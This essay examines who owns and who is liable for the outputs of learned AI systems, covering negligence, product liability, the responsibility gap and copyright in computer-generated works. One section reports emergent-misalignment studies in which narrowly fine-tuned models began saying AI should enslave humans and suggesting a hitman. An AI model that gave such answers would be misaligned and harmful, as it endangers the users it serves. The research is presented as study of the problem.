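# Who is responsible when a learned system acts: authorship and liability for machine outputs

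## Programmed and learned systems, and what the law asks about them

When a computer produces a text, a picture, a diagnosis or a decision, lawyers may have to settle authorship, which is whether any person counts as the author of the output and so can own the copyright in it, and liability, which is who has to pay if the output injures someone or costs them money. For most of the history of computing, both problems had a convenient starting point, because a person had written the instructions that the machine followed. Software of this kind is a programmed system, whereas the behaviour of a learned system comes from numbers adjusted during training on data. A company that trains a language model makes many choices about it, but no employee writes down how the model will answer a given question, and often nobody can explain afterwards why it gave the answer it did. Courts and legislatures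 in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have had to decide what to do with rules that developed around programmed systems.

An imaginary case illustrates the difference (the numbers are invented). A pharmacy offers an assistant that returns a dose when someone enters a drug and a patient's age and weight. It answers 2 million questions a year. In the programmed version, the dose comes from a table, and somebody misplaced a decimal point in one line. Everyone who asks about that drug at that weight gets the same wrong dose, and everyone else gets the right one. In the learned version, a trained model generates the dose, and 1 answer in 20,000 is wrong, or 100 a year. Nobody typed those 100 answers, and an engineer who opened the model's files would find no faulty line to correct.

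The firm that built the model is its developer, a term that covers anyone who trains a model or adapts it by further training. The pharmacy is the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own service. The user is whoever types in the question, perhaps a customer or a pharmacist.

### How a written rule produces behaviour, and how training does

To build the programmed assistant, a person who knows the right doses, or a programmer working from their notes, enters the doses in rows and writes instructions for finding the right one: read the drug, read the weight, go to the matching row, return the figure in the last column. The computer follows these instructions, so the same input gives the same output every time. When a dose is wrong, an engineer can trace it to the row and usually to whoever last edited it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission,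 which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes such "rule-based" systems as human expertise encoded in symbols and rules, and as more predictable for that reason. They can still surprise the people who wrote them, since rules that are harmless alone may combine badly in a large program, but the fault is still in a line or combination of lines that a person wrote and another person can read.

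Training begins with a model, which is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. The developer supplies data and an objective, a formula that scores how bad each output is. For a language model the basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text, and the usual score is

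loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If p was 0.20, the loss is 1.61; if p was 0.25, it is 1.39. For every weight w, the training software works out whether a nudge up or down would lower the loss, and by how much, and then takes a small step in that direction:

new w = w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

The developer sets the step size η. The software repeats this update over an enormous quantity of text. According to the Law Commission, a person reading around the clock would need thousands of years to read the data used to train a leading language model.

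Training produces a file of numbers, with no row for ibuprofen. How the model answers a question about ibuprofen depends on weights that are also used for much else, and nobody picked the value of any of them. People did pick the texts, the objective, the length of training and the point at which the result was good enough to sell. Many human choices therefore contribute to a wrong answer, but less directly than the typed decimal point does in a programmed system.

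Developers usually add two more layers to a trained model, fine-tuning and run-time instructions. Fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a smaller, more specific set of data, say several thousand model answers about dosage, and shifts the weights again. A different company from the one that trained the original model often does this. Run-time instructions change the output but not the weights. The pharmacy might place a paragraph of plain English before every question, telling the model to ask for the patient's weight if it is missing. A person wrote this paragraph, and it looks like a written rule, but whether the model follows it depends on training, and sometimes it doesn't. Many systems also choose each token partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

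A learned system may stop learning before it is put into use. Developers commonly freeze the weights when training ends, so the model a patient consults in December has the same weights as the one that passed its tests in March. Other systems keep adjusting their weights in use, based on users' questions and corrections. Between these two, a developer may retrain a model on new data every few months and release a new frozen version. The word "learning" tends to obscure the differences between these arrangements, as does the Law Commission's term, "adaptiveness". The Commission's example is AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players in part with a move that expert observers took for a mistake. AlphaGo developed that strategy in training without anyone teaching it, but a system can already have surprising strategies when its weights are frozen. For a lawyer, the distinction matters mostly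 for evidence and timing. If the model is frozen, one can still examine the version that caused the harm, and any fault in its weights was already there when the developer supplied it.

### A narrow choice with broad effects

A developer's choice can have results far removed from it, as researchers showed in February 2025 when they released the first version of an experiment on what they named emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. In each one, a user asks for some code and the reply is code with an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. The researchers then asked it eight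 open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave bad answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the answers asserted that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with a husband. The rate rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1, but weaker models hardly showed the effect.

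A control model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code did not turn bad, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad change. The effect also did not appear when the training data contained the same insecure code but the user explicitly asked for it, for example for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent the data seems to imply matters more than the code itself, but this remains a hypothesis, and they leave the cause open.

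Other groups soon found the effect with other data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got bad answers up to 40% of the time, according to Betley and colleagues. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect with financial advice, and at first found that about 40 examples of sound advice removed the effect almost at once. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the quick improvement largely disappeared.

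Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test so far, reported in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, on eight openly available models and thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and expressed each change as a share of the increase that was still possible. The average ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models, with no clear relation to model size. Matched harmless datasets produced almost no change. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 across these models on the eight original questions, but it raised discriminatory answers by 0.18 on the broader test. The model with the lowest average may have changed so little because of its architecture, since the fine-tuning method reached only part of it, and Domingues and colleagues ran each combination once. Still, several groups have now reproduced the effect, though its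 size in any particular model is hard to predict.

This matters for liability because the researchers knowingly chose the insecure code, but nobody chose the output about a hitman. A company that fine-tuned a model on careless material in 2024 could have said with some justice that no one expected such a result, since the finding surprised even specialists. That would be harder to argue now.

### Tracing an answer back to its causes

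Suppose one of the hundred wrong doses harms a patient. If the pharmacy kept proper logs, an investigator can recover the question, the run-time instructions, the model version, its settings and the answer. If the model is frozen, the investigator can then ask the same question a thousand times, change the patient's weight or the wording, remove the instructions, and see when the error occurs. Such tests can show, for example, that the model errs more with infants or that the error began with the version released in June. If the developer kept the earlier versions, comparing them may show that a particular round of fine-tuning introduced the fault. Betley and colleagues did this kind of tracing in the emergent misalignment experiment, where they changed one dataset and held the rest fixed, so they could identify which dataset was responsible.

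Tracing an output to a single training example is much harder than tracing it to a dataset. Some methods estimate an example's contribution, in effect by estimating how the output would differ if the example had been left out. Knowing for certain would require retraining the model without it, and nobody will do that for each of several million examples. There may also be no single example to find. Betley and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), mixed good code with bad and needed at least 75% bad code to produce the effect. No single example caused that result in the way the typed decimal point caused the wrong dose. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model, a "toxic persona", that such training strengthens and that also appears on questions unrelated to code. This is a step towards an explanation,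 but it falls short of the kind of reason a pharmacist could give for misreading a label.

According to the Law Commission, even experts who can inspect everything may fail to find out why a system produced a given output, and asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because its reply is another output of the same process. An injured person will probably also need costly expert evidence, and the developer may protect the relevant data as a trade secret. Secrecy can prevent people from tracing the cause of an output even when the system doesn't use machine learning. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin court sentenced a man partly on the basis of a risk score from a tool called COMPAS. The method behind the score was a trade secret, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. One of the judges remarked that the tool's makers had given few answers about how it worked.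 So when a defendant pleads that nobody can know why a system did what it did, it is worth asking whether the defendant is withholding information that could explain it.

### Who can be liable, and for what

A patient cannot sue the dosage assistant because no AI system has legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to be sued in one's own name. Human beings and companies have it, so for now only they can be liable. The Law Commission mentions granting legal personality to AI as a "potentially radical" reform and thinks that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

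The ordinary rule about employers doesn't help much either. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by another person, typically an employee. If the clerk who typed the decimal point was careless, the clerk's employer is liable. The learned assistant does the work of an employee, but it isn't a person, so it can't commit a wrong for which the pharmacy would be vicariously liable. Liability therefore requires fault by a human or by the company itself.

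Usually that means negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) explain its elements for non-lawyers: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. The pharmacy very probably owes its customers such a duty. It is less certain that the developer owes one to a patient it has never heard of. The supply chain may also include firms that collected the data, did the fine-tuning or wrote the surrounding software. The Law Commission notes that the firm nearest to the patient may have had little control over how the system came to behave, while a data supplier at the far end may have had a lot.

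Harm is legally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm. The defendant need not have foreseen the mechanism, so someone who trains a model can't show that a harm was unforeseeable merely because nobody could have predicted the particular wrong answer. In the Law Commission's example, a thoroughly tested domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The injury was still foreseeable, because a machine that moves around a home might hurt a child in some way, however small the chance. A wrong dose from a dosage assistant is foreseeable in the same sense, and with the learned version one can even say how many wrong doses to expect.

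The main dispute will then be about whether the developer took reasonable care. A court would ask who proofread the table, or, for the model, how the developer chose the data, how it tested the result and what it told the pharmacy. Rare errors are hard to find by testing. If the true error rate is 1 in 20,000 and the developer tries 10,000 randomly chosen questions, the chance of seeing no error is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 60,000 questions, each with a correct answer to compare. That does not seem like more than reasonable care for a tool that gives out doses. But if the developer did all that it reasonably could, it was not in breach, and the patient gets no compensation in negligence.

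Causation is a less discussed problem. Lawyers ask first whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and then whether some unconnected event intervened. A defendant may argue that the model's unpredicted output was such an event. In negligence, the conduct that matters is the careless part. If someone had proofread the table, they would have found the bad line and the patient would have been safe. If the developer of the learned version had tested properly and retrained, the yearly errors might have dropped from 100 to 40 (again, invented figures), but it may be possible to give only a probability that this patient's answer would have been among the 40. If careful work would have removed 60 errors in 100, it would more likely than not have removed this one, but not if it would have removed only 30. An English court decides causation on the balance of probabilities,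 but whether it would accept such a purely statistical case is uncertain. The judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, presenting an expert statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, said that few cases in this area had reached the courts, the Law Gazette reported.

Difficulties like these feed the worry, which philosophers had raised by 2004, that a learning machine can do harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. But one person can also be blamed too much. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who takes all the blame because they were closest to the machine. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver received a criminal sentence. Uber's self-driving unit settled the family's civil claim, and prosecutors said that the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object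 that the focus on her drew attention away from decisions higher up. In the pharmacy, the obvious candidate for a liability sink is the pharmacist who read the dose off the screen.

### Liability without fault: the 1985 Directive and the 1987 Act

Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Europe adopted a version of it for products well before trained models became a concern. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) called liability without fault the only adequate way to achieve "a fair apportionment of the risks inherent in modern technological production". Article 1 makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The United Kingdom implemented the directive in Part I of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*.

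A product is defective under the Directive when it does not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The Act uses almost the same test, under which a product is defective if its safety is not "such as persons generally are entitled to expect". Under both, the court must consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when the producer put it on the market. Under the Act, these circumstances also expressly include instructions and warnings. A notice telling customers to check every dose with a doctor would therefore count in deciding what safety they could expect, although a producer cannot contract out of liability under either text.

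This test depends on the product and what the public may expect of it, not on whether anybody wrote the behaviour. A wrong dose is as dangerous from a model as from a table. The table fails the test on any view, but it is less obvious what people may expect of a learned system. An assistant that is right 19,999 times in 20,000 might be safer than a tired pharmacist, and a developer would surely argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The patient would reply that people do expect a dosage tool not to give a dangerous dose, and the 1985 wording supports either argument.

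Other provisions are harder to apply to a model. The Directive covers "all movables" and electricity, and the Act covers "any goods or electricity". Neither mentions software, so an assistant that runs on a remote server may not be a product. This doubt applies equally to the programmed version. The damage must be death, personal injury or harm to private property, so a patient who only lost money has no claim under these rules. A producer is also not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. That defence is of little use to the developer of a frozen model, but it could greatly help the developer of a model that kept learning from the pharmacy's customers.

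The development-risks defence has the most at stake for learned systems. Under Article 7(e), the producer is not liable if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the product went on the market. The British version is more favourable to producers, at least on its face, because the test is whether a producer of products of the same description "might be expected to have discovered the defect". If a little-read research paper had already described the fault, the defence would probably fail under the Directive's wording because the knowledge existed, but under the Act's wording the producer can still argue that no maker of dosage software would have been expected to find it. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Act also requires courts to read Part I as a means of complying with the Directive.

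Whether the defence succeeds for the pharmacy's model depends on what counts as the defect. If the defect is the particular wrong answer, perhaps no one could have found it in advance. If it is the tendency to give a dangerous dose once in 20,000 questions, 60,000 test questions would very likely have revealed it, and the defence is hard to make out. The second description seems better, because a developer sells the model and not any single answer, but the 1985 text does not settle the point. Article 15 also let each member state drop the defence, and in states that have done so the producer is liable for undiscoverable defects as well.

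## 1884 to 2006: authorship when a person wrote the program

Courts had trouble with authorship long before there were computers, because a camera also produces pictures that nobody draws. In 1884 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* whether a photographer could be an author. Napoleon Sarony had taken a portrait of Oscar Wilde in New York in 1882, and a lithographic company had put 85,000 unauthorized copies on the market. The Constitution lets Congress give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings", and the company argued that a photograph was not the writing of an author. It said that light from the sitter fell on a chemically prepared plate, that the rest of the process was mechanical, and that the highest merit of the result was its accuracy.

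Sarony won because of what he had done before the exposure. The trial court had found that he posed Wilde, chose and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted, all "from his own original mental conception". Justice Miller used a dictionary definition of an author as the person to whom a thing owes its origin. On these findings, the portrait owed its origin to Sarony, although he drew none of its lines. Miller conceded that the company's description might be true of ordinary photographs, but said the Court was not ruling on those. Because nobody checked a picture for originality before it received copyright, he also expected a photographer who sued to prove in court that the conception was his own.

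Miller found support in an English case from the year before, *Nottage v Jackson*. The owners of a London studio had arranged with the captain of the Australian cricketers to photograph the team, and sent an employee out of town to do it. The owners registered themselves as the authors and sued over pirated copies. They lost because the judges held that the employee was the author. One judge, Brett, identified the "effective cause" of the picture as the man who had put the players in position, not the owners who had arranged the session.

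### The computer as an inert instrument

By the 1960s American officials were asking the same question about computers that the lithographic company had raised about cameras. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, wrote in 1965 that the crucial question was whether a person had authored the work with a computer's help, or whether its expression was "actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study this and other copyright problems raised by computers and photocopying.

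CONTU's 1978 *Final Report* concluded that a computer contributes no authorship. The commissioners called it an inert instrument, like a camera or a typewriter, "capable of doing only what it is directed to do". They considered artificial intelligence but set it aside, citing a February 1978 letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, for the view that machines able to create works independently were too speculative to consider.

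CONTU concluded from this picture of the machine that a work could have copyright if a human made at least a minimal creative effort when it was produced, and that the author was whoever used the computer. Writing the program or supplying the data gave no claim to authorship of the output, just as writing a novel does not make someone the author of its translation. The computer's user may need the programmer's permission, as a translator may need the novelist's, but the commissioners treated permission as a separate matter.

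One of CONTU's own examples, a program that selects a series of notes and arranges them into a composition, is somewhat hard to fit into this scheme. If the composer also writes the program, there is little difficulty. But a customer might buy the program and merely press a key. The customer uses the computer but hasn't composed anything, while the programmer did the creative work earlier and, on CONTU's view, is not the author of the output, so it may have no author. At the time, the Copyright Office registered computer music only if the applicant had exercised enough control over its production, so it would probably have refused the customer. CONTU recommended no legislation, but it asked Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching the technology. Decades later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled on a picture that the applicant attributed to a machine alone.

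In England, a judge took much the same view of the machine but considered the programmer the author. *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985) concerned a prize competition in which Daily Express readers received cards with five-letter codes and checked them against grids of letters printed in the paper. The Liverpool paper reprinted the grids and argued that they had no copyright because a computer had produced them. Mr Justice Whitford disagreed. A man named Ertel had written the programs, and Whitford thought calling the computer the author was as unrealistic as calling a pen the author of what somebody writes with it.

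The comparison is loose, because the computer generated the letters from a procedure Ertel wrote, whereas a person with a pen forms each letter. Still, anyone could have traced a grid's appearance back to Ertel's instructions, and Whitford considered those enough to make the grids Ertel's work.

### An author by decree

After that decision Britain had no obvious need for a statute. Goold (2021) recounts in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* that the Department of Trade and Industry took the same view in a white paper of April 1986. The department saw three possible authors of a computer's output: the person who wrote the program, the person who supplied the data and the person who ran the machine. It proposed to leave the choice to the ordinary rule, under which the author is whoever provided the essential skill and labour. If no human had provided any, the output would not deserve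 copyright.

Parliament legislated for computer-generated works anyway, in the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Section 178 defines such a work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". If the work is literary, dramatic, musical or artistic, section 9(3) treats the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. A court must therefore first look for a human author in the usual sense, and applies section 9(3) only if it finds none.

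The person whom section 9(3) selects need not have created anything, and need not be a human being. The trade secretary, Lord Young of Graffham, told the House of Lords on 2 November 1988 that the author of a computer-generated work would in many cases be a corporate body (Hansard, 1988). In 1988 the Act used nearly the same words for films and sound recordings, whose "author" was the person who made the arrangements necessary for making them, typically a production company. "Arrangements" can mean arranging what is in a picture, as Brett used the word in 1883, or organizing and paying for the job. In the second sense, the studio owners who lost *Nottage v Jackson* would have had a good claim if a computer had made their picture. Parliament did not say how much of either kind of arranging it required.

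These works get weaker protection than others. Copyright lasts 50 years from the making of the work, while the usual term was then the author's life plus 50 years and is now life plus 70. Lord Young's speech was about a practical consequence of this difference. The bill already let people use an old work by an untraceable author if they could reasonably assume that the author had been dead for 50 years. That test makes no sense when the term doesn't depend on anyone's life, so the government added a second test, which was met if people could reasonably assume that the copyright had expired. The deemed author also gets no moral rights, such as the right to be named or to object to a mutilated version, presumably because those rights protect a creator's personal tie to the work, which by definition nobody has here.

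Parliament heard more about the novelty of the provision than about the need for it. *What makes an AI-generated work original*, an article from The TMCA, cites the claim in Hansard by the bill's proponents that it was the first copyright legislation in the world to address artificial intelligence. Goold notes that an MP named Gould praised the bill in the Commons in April 1988 for tackling the problem "ahead of anybody else in the world". Goold thinks its supporters saw legal certainty as the main advantage.

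*Time to repeal section 9(3)* (2025) uses archival research to trace the provision more specifically to lobbyists. They feared that the previous statute, the Copyright Act 1956, did not adequately protect a computer's output unless a human had directly controlled both its conception and its execution. They asked for a separate right like the one in films and sound recordings. According to the article, their fear was misplaced because courts have been willing to give ordinary copyright to highly automated output, as Whitford had already done in 1985.

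Other countries copied the rule. Goold names New Zealand, which did so in its Copyright Act of 1994, and Ireland, which did so in 2000. Hong Kong, India and South Africa have similar provisions. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, an account of the British government's move towards repeal, is therefore mistaken in claiming that no other jurisdiction has such a provision.

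Goold's main objection is that section 9(3) is inconsistent with the rest of the Act. Literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works get copyright only if they are original, which in 1988 meant that somebody had put enough skill, labour and judgement into them. Goold argues that only a human can supply these. A work with enough human input therefore has a human author and isn't computer-generated, while a work without it isn't original and gets no copyright, so section 9(3) applies to neither.

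One solution would be to treat computer-generated works like films and sound recordings, which need not be original as long as they are not copied from earlier ones. Goold rejects this because the section expressly covers the kinds of work that must be original, an objection that is hard to answer on the wording of the Act. Even if the reading were possible, Goold sees no good reason to grant a monopoly over works that nobody put any creativity into, especially when computers make them cheap to produce. Lobbying may explain the inconsistency, since industry asked for a right modelled on the one in films, and Parliament put film-style wording among the rules for works that need an author's originality.

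### Who made the picture of the pool table

In *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), the English judge Mr Justice Kitchin applied the section despite this puzzle. He had to decide who authored the images in a coin-operated arcade game called Pocket Money. David Jones, a director of Nova, had designed the game in 2001, written the program and produced the graphics. The player pays £1, sees a pool table from above and turns a knob to swing the cue around the white ball. A power bar rises and falls, and the player presses a button when it shows the right strength. The player wins money by potting balls before the time runs out. Nova claimed that two rival pool games, Jackpot Pool and Trick Shot, infringed its copyright.

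Nova relied on the frames that appeared on the screen during play, which the program put together from Jones's picture files. Nova did not accuse its rivals of copying the files themselves. The computer's memory held a picture of the table, pictures of the balls and many pictures of the cue, each at a different angle. When the player turned the knob, the program selected the cue at the matching angle and laid it over the table with the balls. A rapid series of these frames made the cue appear to move.

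Kitchin began with the picture files. Jones had made them with on-screen brushes, pencils and a colour palette, and the result was so close to painting or drawing that they counted as graphic works, a kind of artistic work. The frames were artistic works too, which the defendants did not seem to dispute. Kitchin said that either Jones or the program he wrote had created the frames, and saw no need to decide which. Jones was the author in the ordinary way if he had created them himself, and was still the author under section 9(3) if the program had, because he had devised how the elements of the game looked and "the rules and logic by which each frame is generated", and had written the program.

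The player had some claim to authorship, because how far they turned the knob and when they pressed the button affected how each frame looked. Kitchin held that this input involved no artistic skill or labour. Nor had the player undertaken any of the necessary arrangements: "All he has done is to play the game." Under CONTU's approach, the player would have been the natural candidate, as the person employing the computer, but would have failed for lack of creative effort. The English statute let Kitchin treat the programmer as the author instead.

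Goold reads the judgment as equating "arrangements" with artistic skill and labour, which would support the view that a computer-generated work must be original. That seems to go further than Kitchin did. He gave as separate reasons that the player contributed no artistic skill and that the player took no part in the arrangements. Jones had supplied both, so Kitchin did not have to decide whether they were the same thing. The question would have arisen if a company had paid for the program but devised none of it.

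The ruling on authorship also did not affect the result. Kitchin rejected all of Nova's claims, and the Court of Appeal found no infringement either in March 2007, according to *Computer software copyright*, a note on the appeal by the law firm CMS. When Goold wrote in 2021, Nova's case was still the only one to have interpreted section 9(3).

Jones had not chosen each frame. Suppose, with invented figures, that the game stored 360 pictures of the cue and that each of eight balls could lie in any of 10,000 places. Ignoring overlaps, there would be 360 × 10,000⁸ possible frames, or about 3.6 × 10³⁴. Jones can have seen almost none of them. Kitchin relied on this variety when he rejected Nova's separate claim that the game was a dramatic work. The sequence of images changed every time someone played, so the game did not have enough unity to be performed.

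Jones was the author of the frames because each one consisted of pictures he had made, combined by rules he had written. Given the position of the knob and the balls, he could have worked out on paper what the screen would show. Ertel's relation to the newspaper grids was much the same. The developer of a trained image generator also writes a program, but that program adjusts weights, and nobody has drawn the cue or written the rule that puts it next to the ball.

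## 2004 to 2020: the argument that learning leaves nobody responsible

Jones was the author of the pool game's frames because he had written the rules that produced them. Two years before that judgment, Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre, had considered machines whose rules nobody writes. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that the makers of a machine that learns lose control of what it does, and that nobody can then fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes.

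Matthias began with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies what a machine will do and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode. Occasionally no one is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay and the rover falls into a hole, nobody has done anything wrong, and society bears the loss.

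Now suppose that the rover learns. It photographs each stretch of ground, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. When this rover falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sensible and free of bugs, and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In numbered form, the argument is:

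1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do in the light of them.
2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Without that prediction they do not have the necessary control.
4. Nobody else has it either.
5. So nobody is responsible for harm that results from what the machine has learned.

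Matthias says in an early footnote that the article treats moral and legal responsibility together, "including liability". Matthias thought the gap threatened the foundations of liability law, and that society would have to either give up learning machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

### What a maker would have to predict

The claim about prediction comes from a short history of programming in which programmers gradually lose control. They can read and correct written rules, but they can only infer what a neural network has learned by testing it. They have the least control over systems that keep learning in use, because these systems improve by trial and error and their designers must allow the errors.

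Matthias gives the example of a system that controls sixteen elevators in a 90-floor building. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the system should learn to leave idle elevators there, and it should stop doing so afterwards. No engineer could have tested in advance the exact settings it would have midway through the conference. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning, and weaker for a model with frozen weights, which the developer can at least test in the form customers will use.

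But it isn't obvious that responsibility requires predicting the particular act. Negligence law doesn't require it, and the developer of the dosage assistant can at least know how many wrong answers to expect. Matthias considered this reply in another footnote and rejected it, because a statistic about how most elevators perform doesn't guarantee that a given elevator will work. That is true, but people are often responsible without any such guarantee. If a bottling company knew that one bottle in 20,000 would burst and could easily have used stronger glass, few people would excuse it on the grounds that it couldn't predict which customer would lose an eye.

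Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without proper warnings, but called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safer kind to sell. The concession seems to damage the argument more than Matthias acknowledged. Whoever decided to sell the machine had control over that decision, even if they had none over what the machine did on a particular occasion, and they can be blamed if the decision was careless.

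The argument is stronger when the decision was good. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. A healthy patient is then diagnosed with cancer, with the distress and expense that follow. The designers made a defensible choice and disclosed the system's limits. An expert could check each result, but a clinic with an expert available wouldn't need the machine. It is hard to find anyone to blame, though one might call it an accident, like the loss of the first rover.

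### Paying without being to blame

The most direct reply to Matthias is that someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that makers often can't predict a learning robot, and in fact give further grounds for it. They discuss a mathematical theory of learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Roughly, the theory identifies problems for which a learner can meet the condition

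P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error rate one is willing to accept and δ is the chance that the learner does worse. This would be a useful thing to print in a robot's manual. Unfortunately, some fairly simple problems provably have no such solution, and for many practical ones nobody can check whether the theory's assumptions hold. Even where they do, the formula counts errors without measuring how bad they are. An error rate of 1 in 20,000 is the same number whether the wrong doses are slightly too low or lethal.

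Marino and Tamburrini reject the premise that responsibility always requires control. In their view, the premise holds for moral blame, but Matthias wrongly extended it to other kinds of responsibility. The law already makes people pay for damage they didn't control: parents pay for what their children do, owners for their pets, factory owners for their workers, and producers for their goods. One justification is the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, that whoever takes the benefits should also take the burdens. For learning robots, Marino and Tamburrini propose that society decide which damage it can tolerate and how to share the cost of compensation. They admit that adapting the old rules will be difficult, but they see no conceptual gap in the law.

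The producer is the best of these examples, because strict liability doesn't require prediction. The parent example is weaker. As Marino and Tamburrini describe them, parents are liable when they fail to educate or supervise a child properly, and parents do control supervision. Vicarious liability for workers doesn't apply to robots, because robots can't commit a wrong.

Strict liability therefore escapes Matthias's argument in principle. Whether it would have helped the people in Matthias's own examples is another matter, and the 1985 European Directive gives mixed results:

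- An advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. The child has a personal injury and probably a good claim. The producer could say that the gallop did not exist when it sold the robot, but the child's lawyer would answer that the defect was the robot's freedom to learn such a gait around children, which it had from the start.
- An elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so this claim fails whether the elevator learned or not.
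- The patient with the false diagnosis would have to show that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect. That would be difficult if its makers had openly said that it produced many false alarms.

The development-risks defence also makes liability depend partly on knowledge again, though not on knowledge of the particular accident. A legislature can therefore close the gap in compensation, but the European legislature had closed only part of it. Matthias knew about product liability, and noted that the legal interest of the elevator case varied from country to country. Matthias thought the moral question would remain even where nobody was legally liable.

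Marino and Tamburrini would say it is fair to charge a company for harm it could not prevent, because the company expects to profit. The statistics that Matthias found unhelpful also make this practical. A failure rate may be little help in deciding whom to blame for one failure, but an insurer needs it to estimate compensation. Suppose the 100 wrong doses cost an average of £2,000 each in compensation (an invented figure). That is £200,000 a year, or 10 pence for each of the 2 million questions. The developer can add 10 pence to the price or buy insurance without knowing which patients will be hurt.

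### What compensation leaves out

Victims often want more than money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can create a gap in each:

- **Culpability** is blame for wrongdoing. There is a gap if a car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis.
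- **Public accountability** is the corresponding duty of officials towards citizens. The secret risk score in *State v Loomis* is an obvious example.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals before anything has gone wrong. Engineers and managers may not see this as their job, or may lack the means to do it.

Under this scheme, Matthias wrote only about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the problem, since large organizations have always been able to spread a decision so widely that everyone has an excuse. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software firms, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards and license people to drive. Learning makes it even harder to say what each of them should have foreseen.

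They call Matthias's position "fatalism" and argue that people can still bear some blame when a system's behaviour is unpredictable. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour can be to blame for that decision. They are also wary of relying on compensation alone, because a rich company can pay and carry on as before, and a reckless design creates no liability until it hurts someone. Both objections are fair, but they are reasons to supplement strict liability rather than reject it.

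Other writers think that Matthias's gap is harmless or imaginary. Simpson and Müller compare learning machines with bridges. A bridge can collapse even though everyone involved took proper care, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows and does not fall unfairly on particular people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts know roughly what proper care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for AI is still in dispute. They would not leave that question to engineers, and they note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what doctors consider acceptable.

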